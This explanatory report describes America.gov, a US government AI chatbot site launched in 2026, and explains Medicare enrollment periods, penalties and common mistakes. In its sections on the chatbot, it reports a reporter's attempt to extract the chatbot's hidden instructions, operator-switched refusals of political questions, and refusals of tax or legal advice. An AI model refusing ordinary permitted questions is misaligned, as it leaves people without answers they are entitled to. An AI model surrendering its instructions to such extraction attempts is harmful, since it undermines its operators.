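# Medicare enrollment on America.gov: what the site does now and what is planned for 2027

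## What is America.gov, and who built it?

America.gov is a US government website where people ask about federal services in their own words and get an AI-generated answer with links to official pages. It went live on 29 September 2026. From the first day it could explain how to enroll in Medicare, but people still had to apply on another federal site. The Trump administration has promised a version in early 2027 that will take applications.

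Medicare's own site, *Welcome to Medicare*, defines the program as federal health insurance for people aged 65 or older and for some younger people with disabilities. The Social Security Administration (SSA) signs people up for the basic hospital and doctor coverage, according to AARP's *Will I Be Automatically Enrolled in Medicare at 65?* (2018). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program and Medicare.gov, where people compare private plans.

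### The launch

President Donald Trump presented the site on a Tuesday morning at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, shortly before a planned White House lunch with the heads of AI companies. In his speech, he called it "a reinvention of your government for the 21st century and beyond" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). He also signed an executive order (the America.gov order) that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*).

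America.gov draws its answers from a very large number of government pages, so people no longer have to know which agency to look for. Its slogan is that it turns "29,000 websites into one", but so far this is true only for reading information. The agency sites still exist, and the answers link to them. Someone who asks about Medicare gets an explanation on America.gov, then has to go to the SSA or Medicare site to act on it.

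It is also unclear what the figure of 29,000 refers to. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, describes it as the number of government websites, while Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, writes of "official sources", which could include more than websites. Thirteen months earlier, the White House had put the total number of federal websites at about 26,000. The difference of about 3,000 more likely comes from different ways of counting than from new websites, since the government was running a campaign to tidy up its websites during that time.

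Associated Press reporters asked the site about the 2020 election and got an answer that contradicted Trump's claims of fraud (*Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, ABC News, 2026). While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began to refuse such questions as political. Several different questions drew the same refusal, so this looks like a rule that someone switched on rather than ordinary variation in a model's answers. The reporters did not identify who made the change. The site's answers on any subject can change within hours if the people running it decide to step in.

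### Answers first, applications later

America.gov has a current version and a planned one, and people often confuse the two.

The first phase, the site as launched, answers questions and links to agency pages. Users need no account. They can upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask what it means, or speak their question in English, Spanish or French. Oberoi notes that the tool can guide people through an application but cannot submit it. For instance, a question about claiming Social Security retirement benefits returns the earliest claiming age, how far ahead a person can apply, where to apply and what information to have ready. Medicare currently works the same way. The site can explain how to compare Medicare plans, one of the tasks Scribner lists, but users have to choose and join a plan elsewhere.

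The second phase is promised by early 2027. People will then be able "to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place," according to the site's "coming soon" page, which Scribner quotes. Oberoi found three examples attached to that promise: enrolling in Medicare, applying for a passport, and finding a federal job. Stan adds that people are also meant to be able to track these services, so the site would presumably have to keep some link to a person's case after they submit a form.

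The "early 2027" date on the site applies to forms and applications in general. Medicare is given as an example, without a commitment that it will be among the first forms to work. A CNN report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Trump Administration Launches New AI-Powered 'America.gov' Website* (2026), was vaguer about the timing and put the most advanced functions at "some point in 2027". In the same report, Joe Gebbia, who leads the team behind the site, described this kind of convenience across every government service as a vision for "one day".

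That CNN report also shows how the two phases get mixed up. It opens by describing America.gov as a one-stop shop for tasks such as renewing a passport or enrolling in Medicare, so a reader who stopped there would think Medicare enrollment was already available. Further down, it explains that the current version provides only "answers".

The timing matters more for Medicare than for passports because people already in Medicare can change their plans during open enrollment, which runs from 15 October to 7 December each year. America.gov launched about two weeks before open enrollment began in 2026, so that entire period falls within the site's first phase. Even if the second phase arrives on time, the next open enrollment will not start until October 2027.

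### The National Design Studio

The National Design Studio, a group of designers and engineers inside the White House, built America.gov. Trump created the studio on 21 August 2025, thirteen months before the site launched, with an executive order, the White House's *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025). The order also started a wider initiative called "America by Design". The complaint behind the order was that federal online services had fallen behind in usability and looks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), 45% of federal websites did not work well on a phone, and fewer than 20% used code from the US Web Design System, the government's shared kit of page designs and components.

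The studio partly replaced earlier government teams that did similar work. Trump's administration had already eliminated one, 18F, and turned another, the US Digital Service, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation of early 2025. Both teams had helped set up the Web Design System, according to FedScoop's *Trump targets federal web design in new executive order*.

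The 2025 order gave the studio the fairly modest job of advising agencies on design, helping to recruit designers from the private sector and cutting duplicated costs. It directed agency heads to consult the studio's chief design officer and produce "initial results" by 4 July 2026. It does not mention artificial intelligence, a chatbot or a single website for all federal services. America.gov is a much bigger undertaking than the usability advice described in the order, especially if agencies have to connect their application systems to a website they don't run. That may be one reason why Trump signed a second order at the launch.

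Before America.gov, the National Design Studio built smaller sites, each on a single subject. It lists seven, including one for federal employees' retirements and TrumpRx, which shows discounted cash prices for prescription drugs. The studio says its larger purpose is to recover the more than ten billion hours that Americans lose every year dealing with their government. It links that figure to a federal document covering 2018 to 2021, so the figure is several years old. The figure also includes paperwork of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a Medicare applicant might save.

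Gebbia runs the studio. He co-founded Airbnb, the home-rental company, and is the first US chief design officer. He told Dezeen in *America's first chief design officer Joe Gebbia* that being a presidential initiative gave the work "all the air cover". A small team without that backing would have trouble getting dozens of agencies to cooperate. His formal position is a little odd, because the 2025 order puts an administrator, who reports to the office of the White House chief of staff, at the head of the studio and makes the chief design officer a post within it. When Government Executive (2026) looked into this in February, the White House did not clarify who the administrator was.

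Edward Coristine, a 20-year-old who worked for DOGE, is the other person mentioned in connection with America.gov. An unfriendly Daily Beast headline, *Trump Sucks Up to the Notorious DOGE Goon Known as ‘Big Balls’*, suggests that Trump has praised him in public. It remains unclear what Coristine did on the site, while Gebbia's role is much better established.

The studio's critics mostly object to its lack of accountability. AltNDS's *Tracking the National Design Studio*, a watchdog project, objects that the studio has expanded from design into voter registration, passports and the government's main sign-in system, all from within the Executive Office of the President, where the usual rules on public disclosure do not apply. If that is right, outsiders will find it harder to learn how America.gov was built than how an ordinary agency's site was built. The project seems to overstate one charge,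 that 4 July 2026 was a reporting deadline that passed with no public accounting. The order required agencies to produce results by that date but did not require anyone to publish a report.

The 2025 order set up a temporary organization within the studio that ends after three years, on 21 August 2028. If the second phase arrives in early 2027, the temporary organization will have about a year and a half left. The rest of the studio can continue after that, because the end date applies only to the temporary part.

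### The operator and the AI suppliers

The studio built the site, but the General Services Administration (GSA) operates it. GSA handles purchasing, buildings and shared technology for the rest of the government. America.gov therefore has a permanent home in an ordinary agency, whatever happens to the studio. Neither the studio nor GSA has any authority over Medicare. SSA and CMS keep that authority, but a mistake about Medicare on America.gov would be on a site that neither of them runs.

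Gebbia told CNBC and the Wall Street Journal that the site uses two AI models, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Scribner notes that America.gov does not prominently identify its models, so most users probably don't know whose model generated the answers they read. Scribner also doesn't report how the site divides work between the two, such as whether one checks the other's answers, each takes different questions, or one is a backup.

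Google confirmed its role on launch day. Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, describes the company as a "technology partner" that is using Gemini to help 100 million people reach federal services. "Technology partner" is a public relations term that leaves unclear whether the government pays Google and under what contract.

One obvious candidate is "Gemini for Government", an agreement with Google that GSA announced on 21 August 2025, the same day Trump signed the design order. Under the agreement, any federal agency could get a package of Google's AI tools for $0.47. FedScoop reported that this price covered one year and that the offer would stand through 2026.

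Later reports do not fit those dates well. On 10 September 2026, Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, reported that the Gemini agreement was due to expire at the end of that month, the day after America.gov went live. Two months later, Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported that the 47-cent deal had expired on Sunday 15 November and that Google had extended it again. The "again" implies an earlier extension, presumably the one that carried the deal past September. Because 47 cents was the price under the deal that expired in November, it may no longer be the price.

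GSA and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether America.gov runs under this agreement. Scribner and Oberoi both cover Google's involvement in their launch reports, but neither names a contract. The agreement may cover the site, since GSA negotiated the deal and also operates the site, and the package includes Gemini models and Google's cloud services as well as finished products. But GSA's announcement describes tools for federal employees: search across an agency's own files, image and video generation, the research assistant NotebookLM, and a way for staff to make their own AI agents. A flat fee of 47 cents would also be a strange way to pay for a public website, because there is no natural limit on how many questions people ask and each answer costs the supplier money. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA, the subject of Robles's September report, had just moved from a flat fee to charging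 by use. A separate arrangement for America.gov therefore seems more likely, but this is only an inference.

The Google agreement could not cover Grok, which is xAI's model. GSA made a separate agreement with xAI in September 2025 that gives agencies access to Grok and a way to get subscriptions that meet stricter federal security standards (GSA, 2025). America.gov may use that agreement or a contract of its own, and the terms for the public site are also unknown.

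## How does a person enroll in Medicare, and where do people go wrong?

"Enrolling in Medicare" can mean three things, and news reports about America.gov tend not to distinguish them. People join Parts A and B, the government-run coverage, through SSA. They choose a private plan, either Medicare Advantage or a Part D drug plan, through Medicare.gov, a phone line, an insurer or a broker. People already in the program can change their private plans during open enrollment each autumn.

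A person has to enroll in Parts A and B first, because Advantage plans require both and separate drug plans require at least one. Mistakes in joining Part B tend to cost the most. People can join only in certain months, and those who join late pay a higher premium, usually for life.

### What people are signing up for

Part A, hospital insurance, helps pay for hospital stays, skilled nursing facilities, hospice and home health care. Part B helps pay for doctors, outpatient treatment, preventive care and equipment such as wheelchairs. Together they make up Original Medicare, which people can use with any doctor or hospital in the country that accepts Medicare. After a yearly deductible, patients usually pay 20% of the approved cost of Part B services, with no yearly limit on the total they pay. They can buy Medigap, private insurance that covers some of their share of Original Medicare's costs,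 and can add a Part D plan for prescription drugs.

Under the alternative, Medicare Advantage, a private company provides the Part A and Part B benefits, usually with drug coverage and extras such as dental care. The plan caps what members pay for covered care each year, but they may have to use its network of doctors and get its approval before some treatments. Members still pay the Part B premium, and they can't use Medigap to cover the plan's charges.

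About 99% of people with Medicare pay no premium for Part A because they have at least 40 quarters (ten years) of work subject to Medicare tax, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026). The rest can buy it for $328 or $597 a month in 2027, depending on how long they or a spouse worked. Part B has a premium for everyone. The standard amount will be $209.40 a month in 2027, up from $202.90 in 2026, and roughly 9% of people with Part B pay more because they have high incomes.

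### Who joins automatically and who has to apply

SSA automatically enrolls people who are already receiving benefits from Social Security or the Railroad Retirement Board, which runs a separate pension system for railroad workers, at least four months before they turn 65. Their Parts A and B coverage starts on the first day of the month they turn 65, as KFF's *Enrollment Information for People New to Medicare* (2025) explains, and their Medicare card should arrive in the mail three months before their birthday.

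They can turn down Part B, but only before the start date on the card. If they do nothing, they keep it, and the premium comes out of their monthly benefit. Turning down Part A is much harder. According to CMS's *5 things you need to know about signing up for Medicare*, they would have to withdraw the original Social Security claim and pay back all the cash benefits.

Automatic enrollment also covers disabled people under 65 once they have received disability benefits for 24 months. People with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, skip that wait and get Medicare in the month their disability benefits begin. People overlook two exceptions. Residents of Puerto Rico get Part A automatically but have to request Part B on a separate form. People who qualify through kidney failure have to apply, although their dialysis facility fills in the medical form and sends it to SSA.

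Everyone else has to apply. For people born in 1960 or later, Social Security's full retirement age is 67, so anyone who waits for a full pension reaches Medicare age two years earlier and has to apply for Medicare separately. MedPAC's *Beneficiary enrollment in Medicare* (2019), from the commission that advises Congress on the program, found that 65-year-olds who had not contacted Social Security received no notice about enrolling from either SSA or CMS. The agencies may have added reminders since then, but the government still enrolls only the people it is already paying benefits, so the others have to know that they need to apply.

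They also have to qualify, and the rules on immigration status have recently changed. Medicare's 2027 handbook lists who can now get coverage: US citizens and nationals, green card holders, Cuban-Haitian entrants, and people living lawfully in the US under the Compact of Free Association, a set of agreements with three Pacific island states. CMS's *Original Medicare (Part A and B) Eligibility and Enrollment*, last modified in March 2026, says that people who would have to pay for Part A can get Part B only if they are citizens, or green card holders with five continuous years of US residence. The CMS page omits Cuban-Haitian entrants and Compact migrants, and the handbook's list omits the five-year requirement. An immigrant who reads only one of these official sources could easily get the wrong answer.

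### The enrollment periods

Anyone who qualifies for free Part A can sign up at any time after becoming eligible. People who want Part B, or who have to buy Part A, can sign up only during set periods. Private plans have different enrollment periods, and some of the periods have confusingly similar names.

| Period | Dates | What people can do | When coverage starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial enrollment period | Seven months: the three before the month of the 65th birthday, that month, and the three after | Join Parts A and B; choose a private plan | The birthday month for those who sign up before it; otherwise the next month |
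| General enrollment period | 1 January to 31 March each year | Join Part B after missing the initial period | The month after sign-up |
| Special enrollment period for workers | While coverage through a current job lasts, and for eight months after the job or the coverage ends, whichever comes first | Join Part B, normally without a penalty | Usually the month after sign-up |
| Open enrollment | 15 October to 7 December each year | Join, change or drop a private plan, if already in Medicare | 1 January |
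| Medicare Advantage open enrollment | 1 January to 31 March each year | Make one change, if already in an Advantage plan | The month after the plan gets the request |

People born on the first of a month have an initial enrollment period that starts and ends a month earlier. Someone born on 1 June can sign up from February to August, while someone born on 2 June can sign up from March to September.

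The special period for workers exists because many people stay on a health plan from their own or a spouse's employer past 65. They can delay Part B until the job ends. The official pages differ slightly on when the eight months begin. In the handbook, they start the month after the job or coverage ends, while CMS counts from the month it ends. Anyone close to the deadline would be safer using the earlier date.

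Medicare also offers special enrollment periods to people who missed their chance for reasons outside their control. These reasons include losing Medicaid (the state-run insurance for people on low incomes), living through a declared disaster, leaving prison, and having received wrong information from an employer or health plan. Most of these periods last about six months, though people leaving prison get twelve. SSA can also grant a special period, case by case, for "other exceptional conditions", but CMS rules out requests based on "forgetfulness, lack of knowledge, or failure to make premium payments".

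Signing up late for free Part A can lead to a tax penalty for people who pay into a Health Savings Account, a tax-free account for medical costs. Their coverage is backdated by up to six months, though never to before they first became eligible, and people aren't allowed to pay into these accounts while they have Medicare. A 67-year-old who pays in until the day they apply will have broken that rule for six months and may owe the penalty. Medicare advises people to stop paying in six months before they apply.

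### Choosing a private plan

Once people have Parts A and B, they can stay in Original Medicare or look for a private plan. They can compare plans on Medicare.gov, call 1-800-MEDICARE, ask an agent or broker, or get free advice from their State Health Insurance Assistance Program, a network of local counselors.

Automatic enrollment does not include Part D drug coverage. A person whose card arrives in the mail has Parts A and B but no drug plan, and could easily assume that enrollment is complete. People new to Medicare can join a drug or Advantage plan during their initial enrollment period. Those who add Part B later, in the general enrollment period, then have two months to join an Advantage plan.

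After that, people generally have to keep their plan for the rest of the calendar year unless they move, lose other insurance or have another qualifying reason to switch. People who joined an Advantage plan during their initial period can also change their minds within their first three months on Medicare.

### What records an application needs

People apply to SSA online, by phone or at a local office. The agency uses largely the same list of records for Medicare and for retirement benefits, so the list looks more daunting than it is for someone who wants only Medicare. The main items are these:

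- **Age:** a birth certificate or other proof of birth, either the original or a copy certified by the agency that issued it. SSA does not accept photocopies or notarized copies.
- **Citizenship or immigration status:** for people born outside the US, an original or certified document that has not expired.
- **Coverage through a job:** the dates when the job and the group health plan started and ended. People using the special period for workers also submit form CMS-L564, on which the employer confirms the coverage.
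- **Medicaid:** the person's Medicaid number and coverage dates, if they have it.
- **Military service:** discharge papers for anyone who served before 1968.
- **Earnings:** last year's W-2 form, the yearly wage statement from an employer, or a self-employment tax return.

The military papers concern only people applying well past the usual age, because the cutoff is 1968 and someone who turns 65 in 2027 was a small child then. SSA's checklist for online applicants includes the branch and dates of any military service, whatever the year. SSA accepts photocopies of the military papers and the W-2.

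Applicants don't have to send proof that SSA already has from an earlier claim. SSA advises people to apply even if they are missing documents, since its staff can often confirm a birth record directly with the state. It asks people to bring immigration documents and foreign birth records to an office instead of mailing them, because some can't be replaced. A website can't completely take over this step unless the agencies check status electronically.

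The route also depends on which parts of Medicare a person already has. Someone without Part A can apply for Parts A and B together, online or on form CMS-18-F-5. Someone who has Part A and wants to add Part B uses form CMS-40B or its online equivalent. People claiming a special enrollment period for exceptional circumstances fax or mail form CMS-10797 to their local Social Security office. The application planned for America.gov would have to direct people to the right route before they enter anything else.

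### What a late start costs

Medicare calculates the Part B penalty in steps of a full year:

monthly premium = standard premium × (1 + 0.10 × full 12-month periods of delay)

The count runs from the end of the initial enrollment period to the end of the month the person signs up, excluding months of coverage through a current job.

Suppose someone turned 65 in the middle of June 2024, had no other insurance and did nothing about Part B. Their initial enrollment period closed at the end of September 2024. If they sign up in March 2027, during the general enrollment period, they are 30 months late. That makes two full 12-month periods, and the remaining six months don't count:

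$209.40 × (1 + 0.10 × 2) = $251.28

Medicare rounds to the nearest ten cents, so this person pays $251.30 a month, about $500 a year more than someone who joined on time. They will normally pay the extra 20% for as long as they have Part B. The surcharge also grows in dollars because it is a percentage of the premium, which changes each year. In the examples in Medicare's *Avoid late enrollment penalties*, the same 20% came to $37 a month in 2025 and $40.58 in 2026. It will be $41.88 in 2027.

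The surcharge rises in yearly steps, so missing some deadlines costs much more than missing others. If the same person misses the 31 March 2027 deadline, the next general enrollment period opens in January 2028. By then they will be 40 months late, which counts as three full 12-month periods and brings a 30% surcharge, and they will have gone another ten months without Part B.

People who sign up in a special enrollment period usually avoid the penalty, as do people in a Medicare Savings Program, which helps people with low incomes pay their premiums. Part A has a penalty only for the few people who have to buy it. Their premium may go up by 10% for twice as many years as they delayed signing up.

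The Part D penalty is smaller but builds up monthly. It applies to people who go 63 or more days in a row, after their initial enrollment period, without Part D or "creditable" coverage, meaning drug coverage of similar value. Each full month without it adds 1% of a national reference premium to their monthly bill. That premium will be $41.33 in 2027, according to CMS's *Medicare Part D 2027 National Average Monthly Bid Amount Information* (2026). Someone who went 30 months without drug coverage would pay 30% of $41.33, rounded to $12.40 a month, on top of their plan's premium. People who get Extra Help, the federal subsidy for drug costs, don't pay this penalty.

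Far more people pay the Part D penalty than the Part B penalty. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, counted about 2.5 million people paying the Part D penalty in 2022, roughly 5% of those with Part D. In 2021, 779,400 people, or 1.3% of those with Part B, paid the Part B penalty. They paid 27% more on average than they would have without it, which corresponds to a delay of between two and three full years. The penalties are meant to stop people from waiting until they are ill to buy insurance, and some late joiners may have waited deliberately. However, AARP found that some pay because they did not know about the penalties or how to avoid them.

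### Treating the wrong insurance as a reason to wait

Only coverage through a current job lets a person delay Part B, but the rule is easy to misremember as covering anyone with other insurance. The most common source of confusion is probably COBRA, the federal law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan for a time, usually at their own expense. A person on COBRA can have the same plan, card and doctors, but Medicare no longer counts the plan as coverage from a job.

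COBRA often lasts 18 months, longer than the eight months allowed for joining Part B. For example, a 67-year-old who leaves a job at the end of June 2026 might keep the old plan through COBRA until the end of December 2027. The special enrollment period runs out in February 2027 at the latest. If they wait until COBRA ends to sign up for Part B, they have to use the general enrollment period in January 2028. Coverage starts in February, a month after the old plan stopped, with a 10% penalty for 19 months of delay. Even before that, COBRA may have paid only a small part of their bills, because it can treat Medicare as the main insurer for anyone eligible.

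The end of retiree health coverage also does not open a special enrollment period, and a retiree plan may refuse to pay for care if the person lacks Parts A and B. People also cannot rely on coverage bought on the Affordable Care Act marketplace, or on a former employer's plan that continues as part of a severance deal. Health care from the Department of Veterans Affairs is especially confusing because it can count as creditable drug coverage, which protects a veteran from the Part D penalty, but it does not protect against the Part B penalty.

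Medicare warns that even people who are still working may need Part B right away if their employer has fewer than 20 staff. Medicare generally pays first for these workers and the employer's plan pays second, so the plan may not cover the share Medicare would have paid if they don't have Part B. They would not owe a penalty for waiting, but they could face large bills. Whether someone with insurance through work can safely put off Part B therefore depends on whether the job is current and how big the employer is.

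### Missing the Medigap window

People have one six-month period when they can buy a Medigap policy on favorable terms. It starts the first month they have Part B and are 65 or older. After that, insurers can often charge them more or refuse to sell them a policy, although some states give further rights.

Since the six-month Medigap window depends on Part B, people who properly delay Part B while working don't lose it. But a person who accepts Part B at 65 while still on an employer's plan, perhaps because it came automatically, starts the six months when they have little use for Medigap. If they retire two years later, the window will have closed, though they may have other rights to buy a policy, depending on their circumstances and state.

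Choosing Medicare Advantage first can have a similar result. People who join an Advantage plan when they first become eligible at 65 can go back to Original Medicare within the first year and still buy certain Medigap policies. After that, they can return during open enrollment, but an insurer may not have to sell them the Medigap policy that would cap their costs, so the choice can be permanent in practice. Medicare's leaflet on open enrollment also warns that people who drop Medigap to join an Advantage plan may not be able to get the same policy back.

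### Waiting for open enrollment

People can't use open enrollment to join Part B, even though it is the most publicized enrollment period and its name suggests that anyone can enroll. Those who are happy with their plans can ignore it because their coverage normally continues automatically.

Someone who turned 65 in mid-April 2026 and waited for open enrollment in October would miss their initial enrollment period, which ended in July. Unless they have coverage through a current job or another special reason to enroll late, they can't sign up for Part B until January 2027, with coverage starting in February. They owe no Part B penalty because the delay is shorter than 12 months, but they have to pay any doctor's bills from before February themselves. If they already have Part A, they can join a Part D plan during open enrollment, which might well convince them that they have finished enrolling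 in Medicare even though they still lack Part B.

A less costly mistake is for someone turning 65 to think that the advertised 7 December deadline applies to them. A person who turns 65 in mid-February 2027 can join Parts A and B, and choose a first private plan, from November 2026 to the end of May 2027. To have coverage from the start of February, that person needs to sign up by the end of January.

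## What does America.gov do with a Medicare question today?

Suppose the person who turns 65 in mid-February 2027 has health insurance through their job and wants to know whether to join Part B now or wait. They could read Medicare.gov, call 1-800-MEDICARE or ask America.gov. Launch reports describe America.gov's answers about passports, Social Security retirement benefits and investing for a child, but don't seem to include one about joining Medicare. The reports explain the steps clearly enough to follow, but not how the answer to this person would be worded.

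### Asking the question

The homepage opens with a chat box and some suggested questions. Kniep (2026), in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do*, lists five, about registering a business, veterans' care, campsites, Social Security cards and changing a name after marriage. None of the five mentions Medicare, so someone with a Medicare question has to type or speak their own. Because the site doesn't check anyone's identity, a daughter can ask on her father's behalf, whereas SSA would want his permission before discussing his case with her.

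The wording of a question affects the answer. Scribner quotes a line from the site: "The more specific you get, the better we answer." For Part B, the relevant details are the month of birth, whether the insurance comes from a current job, and whether the employer has at least 20 staff. Someone who asks only "Do I need Part B at 65?" leaves out the last two. They can add them in a follow-up question, but only if they know these facts matter. It is unclear whether the site would ask for them.

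Without a sign-in, America.gov has only what this person types, says or uploads. It can't look up whether they already have Part A or whether SSA has received their application, so a Social Security or Medicare number wouldn't help.

Medicare offers a different kind of AI help to people who want answers about their own records. Its page on *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps* describes apps that people choose from a Medicare library. To use one, people prove their identity through ID.me or CLEAR, two private identity-checking companies, then create an account and let the app connect to their Medicare information and health records. The app can explain their own benefits, but they have to trust its maker with their medical history. America.gov gives more general answers and requires much less personal information.

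### From official pages to an answer

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns it learned from a vast amount of existing text. If it answered the Part B question from that training alone, its answer could easily be out of date. For example, a model that finished training before CMS set the 2027 premium can't have learned the figure.

Developers usually deal with this by giving the model relevant documents along with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In general it works like this:

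1. Before anyone asks anything, a program copies the source pages, cuts them into short passages and builds an index. The index often stores each passage as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
2. When a question comes in, the system converts it into numbers in the same way and picks out the closest passages. A question about "still working at 65" can then match a passage about "coverage based on current employment", although the two share hardly any words.
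3. The system sends the model the question, the chosen passages and some standing instructions, such as to use only those passages.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system adds links to the pages where it found the passages.

The model still composes the sentences, so it may blend two passages that concern different people, or fill a gap from its training despite the instructions. The search that runs before it can also fail. If the search misses the passage about employers with fewer than 20 staff, the answer could be that this person can safely wait, even though every link under it is genuine.

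The British government has a chatbot of this type and has published at least part of its design. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* describes a database of official GOV.UK content from which the chatbot generates answers. Some of the official pages contain personal data, which the operators filter out of the database.

Less is public about America.gov. According to the site, "every answer comes from official government websites", with links to them. 鲍's Chinese-language report, *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov，签署行政令要求各机构90天内整合接入*, cites CNBC for the claim that the platform was specially trained to use official federal information as its only source of knowledge. The report also says that changes on government websites reach America.gov immediately.

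The first of these can't be literally true of the models, because Gemini and Grok were trained on far more than government pages before the National Design Studio used them. The studio more likely uses a search and instructions like those above to restrict what the models draw on when they answer, but it could also have trained them further on federal material. The public descriptions fit either method or both.

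The promise about official sources also has at least one exception. Stan, citing a TechCrunch report, noted that typing "play Minecraft" brought up a government-themed rewrite of the poem that ends the video game. Someone evidently planted it as a harmless joke, but it shows that the people who built the site can make it display text that no agency published.

The chatbot's standing instructions are secret. When Lotz tried to get them from the chatbot for *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), it replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions." GSA did not immediately respond to her questions about the limits on the chatbot's answers. There also seems to be no public record of which pages the index includes or how the system finds passages in them.

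The Medicare handbook and the CMS eligibility page disagree about immigrants, so for Medicare it would be especially useful to know how the site handles conflicts between official pages. A system could use the newer page, Medicare.gov rather than the more technical CMS site, or whichever passage best matches the wording of the question. The links give readers some protection because they show which page the answer relied on.

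### Where people go to finish the task

After reading the answer, the person follows a link to another site to complete the task. To enroll in Part B, they go to SSA's site and enter their details from the beginning. Other common tasks worked the same way at launch.

| Task | What the site explained at launch | Where people had to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining Medicare (Parts A and B) | Probably who qualifies, the deadlines and how to apply | SSA: online, by phone or at an office |
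| Comparing Medicare plans | How to compare them | Medicare.gov, 1-800-MEDICARE, an insurer or a broker |
| Replacing a Social Security card | How to get a new one | SSA: online or at an office |
| Renewing a passport | How to renew, with links to sources | State Department: online or by mail |
| Changing an address | How to report a move | Postal Service for mail; SSA for Medicare and Social Security records |
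| Applying for disaster relief | Probably who can get help and how to apply | Federal Emergency Management Agency: online or by phone |

The evidence is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. Scribner lists comparing Medicare plans, replacing a Social Security card and changing an address among the things the site explained, and Oberoi shows an answer about renewing a passport. The CNN report quoted by Slashdot names joining Medicare and applying for disaster relief as tasks the site is meant to help with. Oberoi found that the site takes questions about benefits, forms, deadlines and eligibility in general, so it very likely covers both tasks. The table marks them "probably" because this is an inference.

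One of the site's suggested questions is about updating an address with the Postal Service. For people with Medicare, that is not enough, because redirecting mail does not change the address in SSA's records, which Medicare uses. A move can also open a special period for changing a private plan, and someone who asked only about their mail might never hear about it.

People who are unsure after reading the answer can still talk to a person through Medicare's *Helpful tools* page, which offers a live chat, a phone line and a way to find local organizations that answer Medicare questions. The worker in the example might benefit from this, because a counselor would know to ask how many people work for their employer.

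### What the site declines to answer

America.gov refuses some requests for financial, tax or legal advice, but it may still partly answer the question. Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?" The reply began, "I cannot give investment, tax, or legal advice," and then described some methods that families typically use, including Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

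Several ordinary Medicare questions are close to this line. When to stop paying into a Health Savings Account is a tax question, although Medicare answers it on its own website. Asking whether a severance deal counts as coverage from a current job could look like a request for legal advice. Going by Scribner's example, someone who asks either question might get a disclaimer followed by the general rule. The site also seems to distinguish explaining from advising. Kniep describes uploading a confusing letter from the Internal Revenue Service and getting back a plain-English version, so a tax subject alone doesn't trigger a refusal.

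The political refusals looked like a deliberate rule on launch day, but the answers Lotz and her colleagues at Axios got the next day are harder to explain that way. At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, and an editor in New Jersey also got refusals. But it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz published her report that afternoon, the site was answering her questions again.

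David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question may fall at the edge of what a model treats as too political, so chance decides the outcome. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently, or the site may repeat a stored answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the hidden limits might also push answers toward what the president or his party wants. Nobody outside the project can tell which explanation is right without seeing how the builders set up the site.

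Nesting's explanations would also apply to Medicare. Two people who type the same question at the same moment could get answers that are worded differently or mention different exceptions, without anyone having intervened. A few Medicare subjects are also politically sensitive. For example, people need to know about the recent change in which immigrants qualify, but the parties disagree over it. The reporters who tested the refusals asked about elections, the 6 January attack and Barack Obama's birthplace, so we can learn little from their tests about how the site handles a question about immigrants' eligibility for Medicare.

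### What happens to the words people type

A question about Medicare can easily reveal someone's age, job, income and state of health. America.gov makes several promises about this information.

Kniep writes that the site "first" removes personal details from uploaded letters, presumably before the text reaches Gemini or Grok. She doesn't explain which details it removes or how. Software of this kind commonly looks for patterns, so it can fairly easily detect Social Security numbers, which have nine digits, and Medicare numbers, which have eleven letters and digits in a set order. Identifying details in ordinary sentences are harder to detect. For example, "I left the Toledo plant in June after my wife's stroke" contains no number, but plenty of people in Toledo could work out who wrote it.

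If the software removes a user's date of birth as a personal detail, the model can't work out when that person should sign up for Medicare, because enrollment periods depend on that date. The site invites people to be specific "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", but keeping the date of birth would make an exception to the promise to remove personal details. A user could test whether the date reaches the model by giving their date of birth, asking when their enrollment period ends, and checking whether the answer fits.

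The privacy notice also states that the AI providers keep neither questions nor answers, according to 鲍. That would be stricter than the terms some companies get. Kagi, a search company that offers its customers many different models, publishes how long each supplier keeps customer data: 24 hours for several Gemini models, up to 30 days for others when Kagi reaches them through one of Google's services, and 30 days for Grok. For the privacy notice to be correct, Google and xAI would need to handle the government's data differently from Kagi's. They may well do so, since large customers often negotiate such terms, but the White House did not explain its contracts or safeguards further when the site launched.

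A promise to keep nothing also doesn't stop a company from processing a question and, in principle, looking at it. GSA makes a stronger promise for USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. GSA manages that platform itself, and the companies that supply the models have no access to the questions, responses or uploaded documents. GSA also operates America.gov, but that doesn't mean the same terms apply there.

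America.gov itself may store answers for up to two hours. This saves time and money because if many people ask when open enrollment ends, the system can show them all the same answer without running a model each time. The delay matters little for questions about Medicare's rules, most of which change at most once a year. But changes on agency sites may not show up "immediately", and a wrong answer could keep appearing for a while after someone corrects it.

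Storage is a bigger concern when the question is personal, because the answer often repeats facts from the question, such as "since you are 66 and your COBRA coverage ends in December". The system would probably not show this answer to anyone who asked a different question, but it could keep a copy for those two hours. It isn't clear whether the site stores personal answers or only answers to common questions.

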